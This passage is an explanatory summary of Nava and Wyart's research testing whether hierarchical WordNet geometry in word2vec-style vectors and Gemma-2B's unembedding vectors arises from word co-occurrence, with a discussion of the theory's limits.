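To test the theory on real words, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 WordNet senses whose nouns are single tokens in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They gave each sense one parent, skipping excluded ancestors. They then sampled complete 15-word binary trees, with three levels below the root, from this hierarchy. They found such trees for only 21 root words and used up to 5,000 trees for each.

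They tested the predictions on word2vec-style vectors, computed directly from the 2,048 leading eigenvectors of the measured M without a training run, and on Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors. For each tree, they computed the matrix of dot products between the 15 vectors and compared its leading eigenvectors with those predicted by the fitted curve.

Comparing eigenvectors one by one would be unreliable. The bird–fish and flower–tree patterns have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector. The researchers instead compared the spaces spanned by the first k eigenvectors:

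g(k) = (1/k) × Σ (uₐ · v_b)²,

where the u's are the observed eigenvectors, the v's are the predicted ones, and the sum runs over all pairs of the first k. The result is 1 if the two spaces coincide and k/15 on average for a random space. Adding up g(k) − k/15 for all k from 1 to 15 gives a single score, which is about 0 for random spaces and can't exceed 7.

Both kinds of vectors matched the predictions substantially better than a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all the words. They also did better than a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors in each tree but shuffled their positions. The result held for most of the 144 root words with seven-word trees. It also held with a different formula for f, and for Gemma's vectors without whitening.

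The match was much weaker, though still above the baselines, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B. The input was a single word such as "Cat", and the researchers deliberately did not search for the best layer or prompt. The evidence is therefore mainly about output vectors, whereas many of the probes and steering experiments use hidden layers.

The word2vec-style vectors come from the same table as the curve, so that test mainly checks whether the hierarchy persists despite the scatter around the average. The Gemma test is more independent because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting tokens.

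### Perpendicular category vectors without a language model

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of whether the step from a parent's vector to its child's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. They built word vectors from only the fitted curve and WordNet distances, then estimated category vectors from separate 70% samples of each category's words. The cosines between the steps and the parent vectors clustered near zero, as they did for Gemma, but with a wider spread. The cosines moved away from zero when the researchers assigned random parents or, to address the nonsense-category objection, shuffled the vectors among the words.

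The cosines were not exactly zero, even though these vectors contain no noise. Small deviations are expected under the co-occurrence account, but Park and colleagues derive exact perpendicularity from how a category vector should change the model's output, so any deviation is an imperfection on their account.

### What this implies about mechanisms

The same geometry can therefore arise in vectors that only summarize which words occur together, so finding it in a language model is not evidence that the model has a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. A probe's success in recovering WordNet categories from unembedding vectors is not evidence of such a mechanism either, since the probe may be detecting ordinary word associations.

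The paper concludes that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which is a stronger claim than its experiments support. They show that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry, but not that it is the only cause in Gemma. The theorems apply to any table of dot products that depends on tree distance in the assumed way, whatever its source, so a model that had learned category membership from definitions could have the same eigenvectors. Both explanations could be true, and the model could also use a geometry that first arose from word statistics. Steering experiments could test whether it does.

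An experiment that changes the training text could help separate the explanations, but changing a few word pairs may not be enough. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada et al., 2025) presents a theory that explains an earlier finding that analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen survive even if one removes from the corpus all the word pairs that express the relation. A word's vector depends on its co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, so "king" and "queen" can keep their positions without occurring together. If hierarchies are similarly robust, making "poodle" and "dog" co-occur more often would change little unless the experimenter also changed how both words co-occur with many others.

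### Where the theory stops

The theorems require symmetric trees, in which all words at the same level have the same number of children. WordNet is far less regular. When one branch of a split is larger than the other, their contributions no longer cancel exactly for words outside the split, so the patterns mix. Nava and Wyart treat real hierarchies as perturbed versions of the symmetric case, but they tested only symmetric trees taken from WordNet.

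The theory also assigns each word a single sense. The researchers chose words so that none had two senses in their list, but they did not remove other uses from the text. Every occurrence of "dog", including those in "hot dog", counts toward the same row of M. The theory does not cover how a language model uses context to distinguish these uses.

It also does not explain how transformers, the networks behind current language models, arrive at a similar geometry. He and colleagues show that the text alone does not determine when the structure develops. They trained three small models on the same ten billion tokens in the same order, changing only the learning rate of the unembedding vectors. A higher rate made these vectors develop their structure earlier, with little effect on how well the final model predicted text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies an idealized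 next-token model, where the order of learning still depends on the training objective. With one weighted objective, the model learns all the patterns at the same time.

The theory does not cover part-whole relations. Its distances count only is-a links, and "wheel" is far from "car" in that hierarchy, so if the two words often occur together, the theory treats their association as scatter. The same mathematics could apply to a tree of places, with cities inside countries and countries inside continents, if co-occurrence falls with the number of steps in that tree. Applying it to the parts of objects would be harder, because a part such as "leg" belongs to many wholes, so the network is not a tree.
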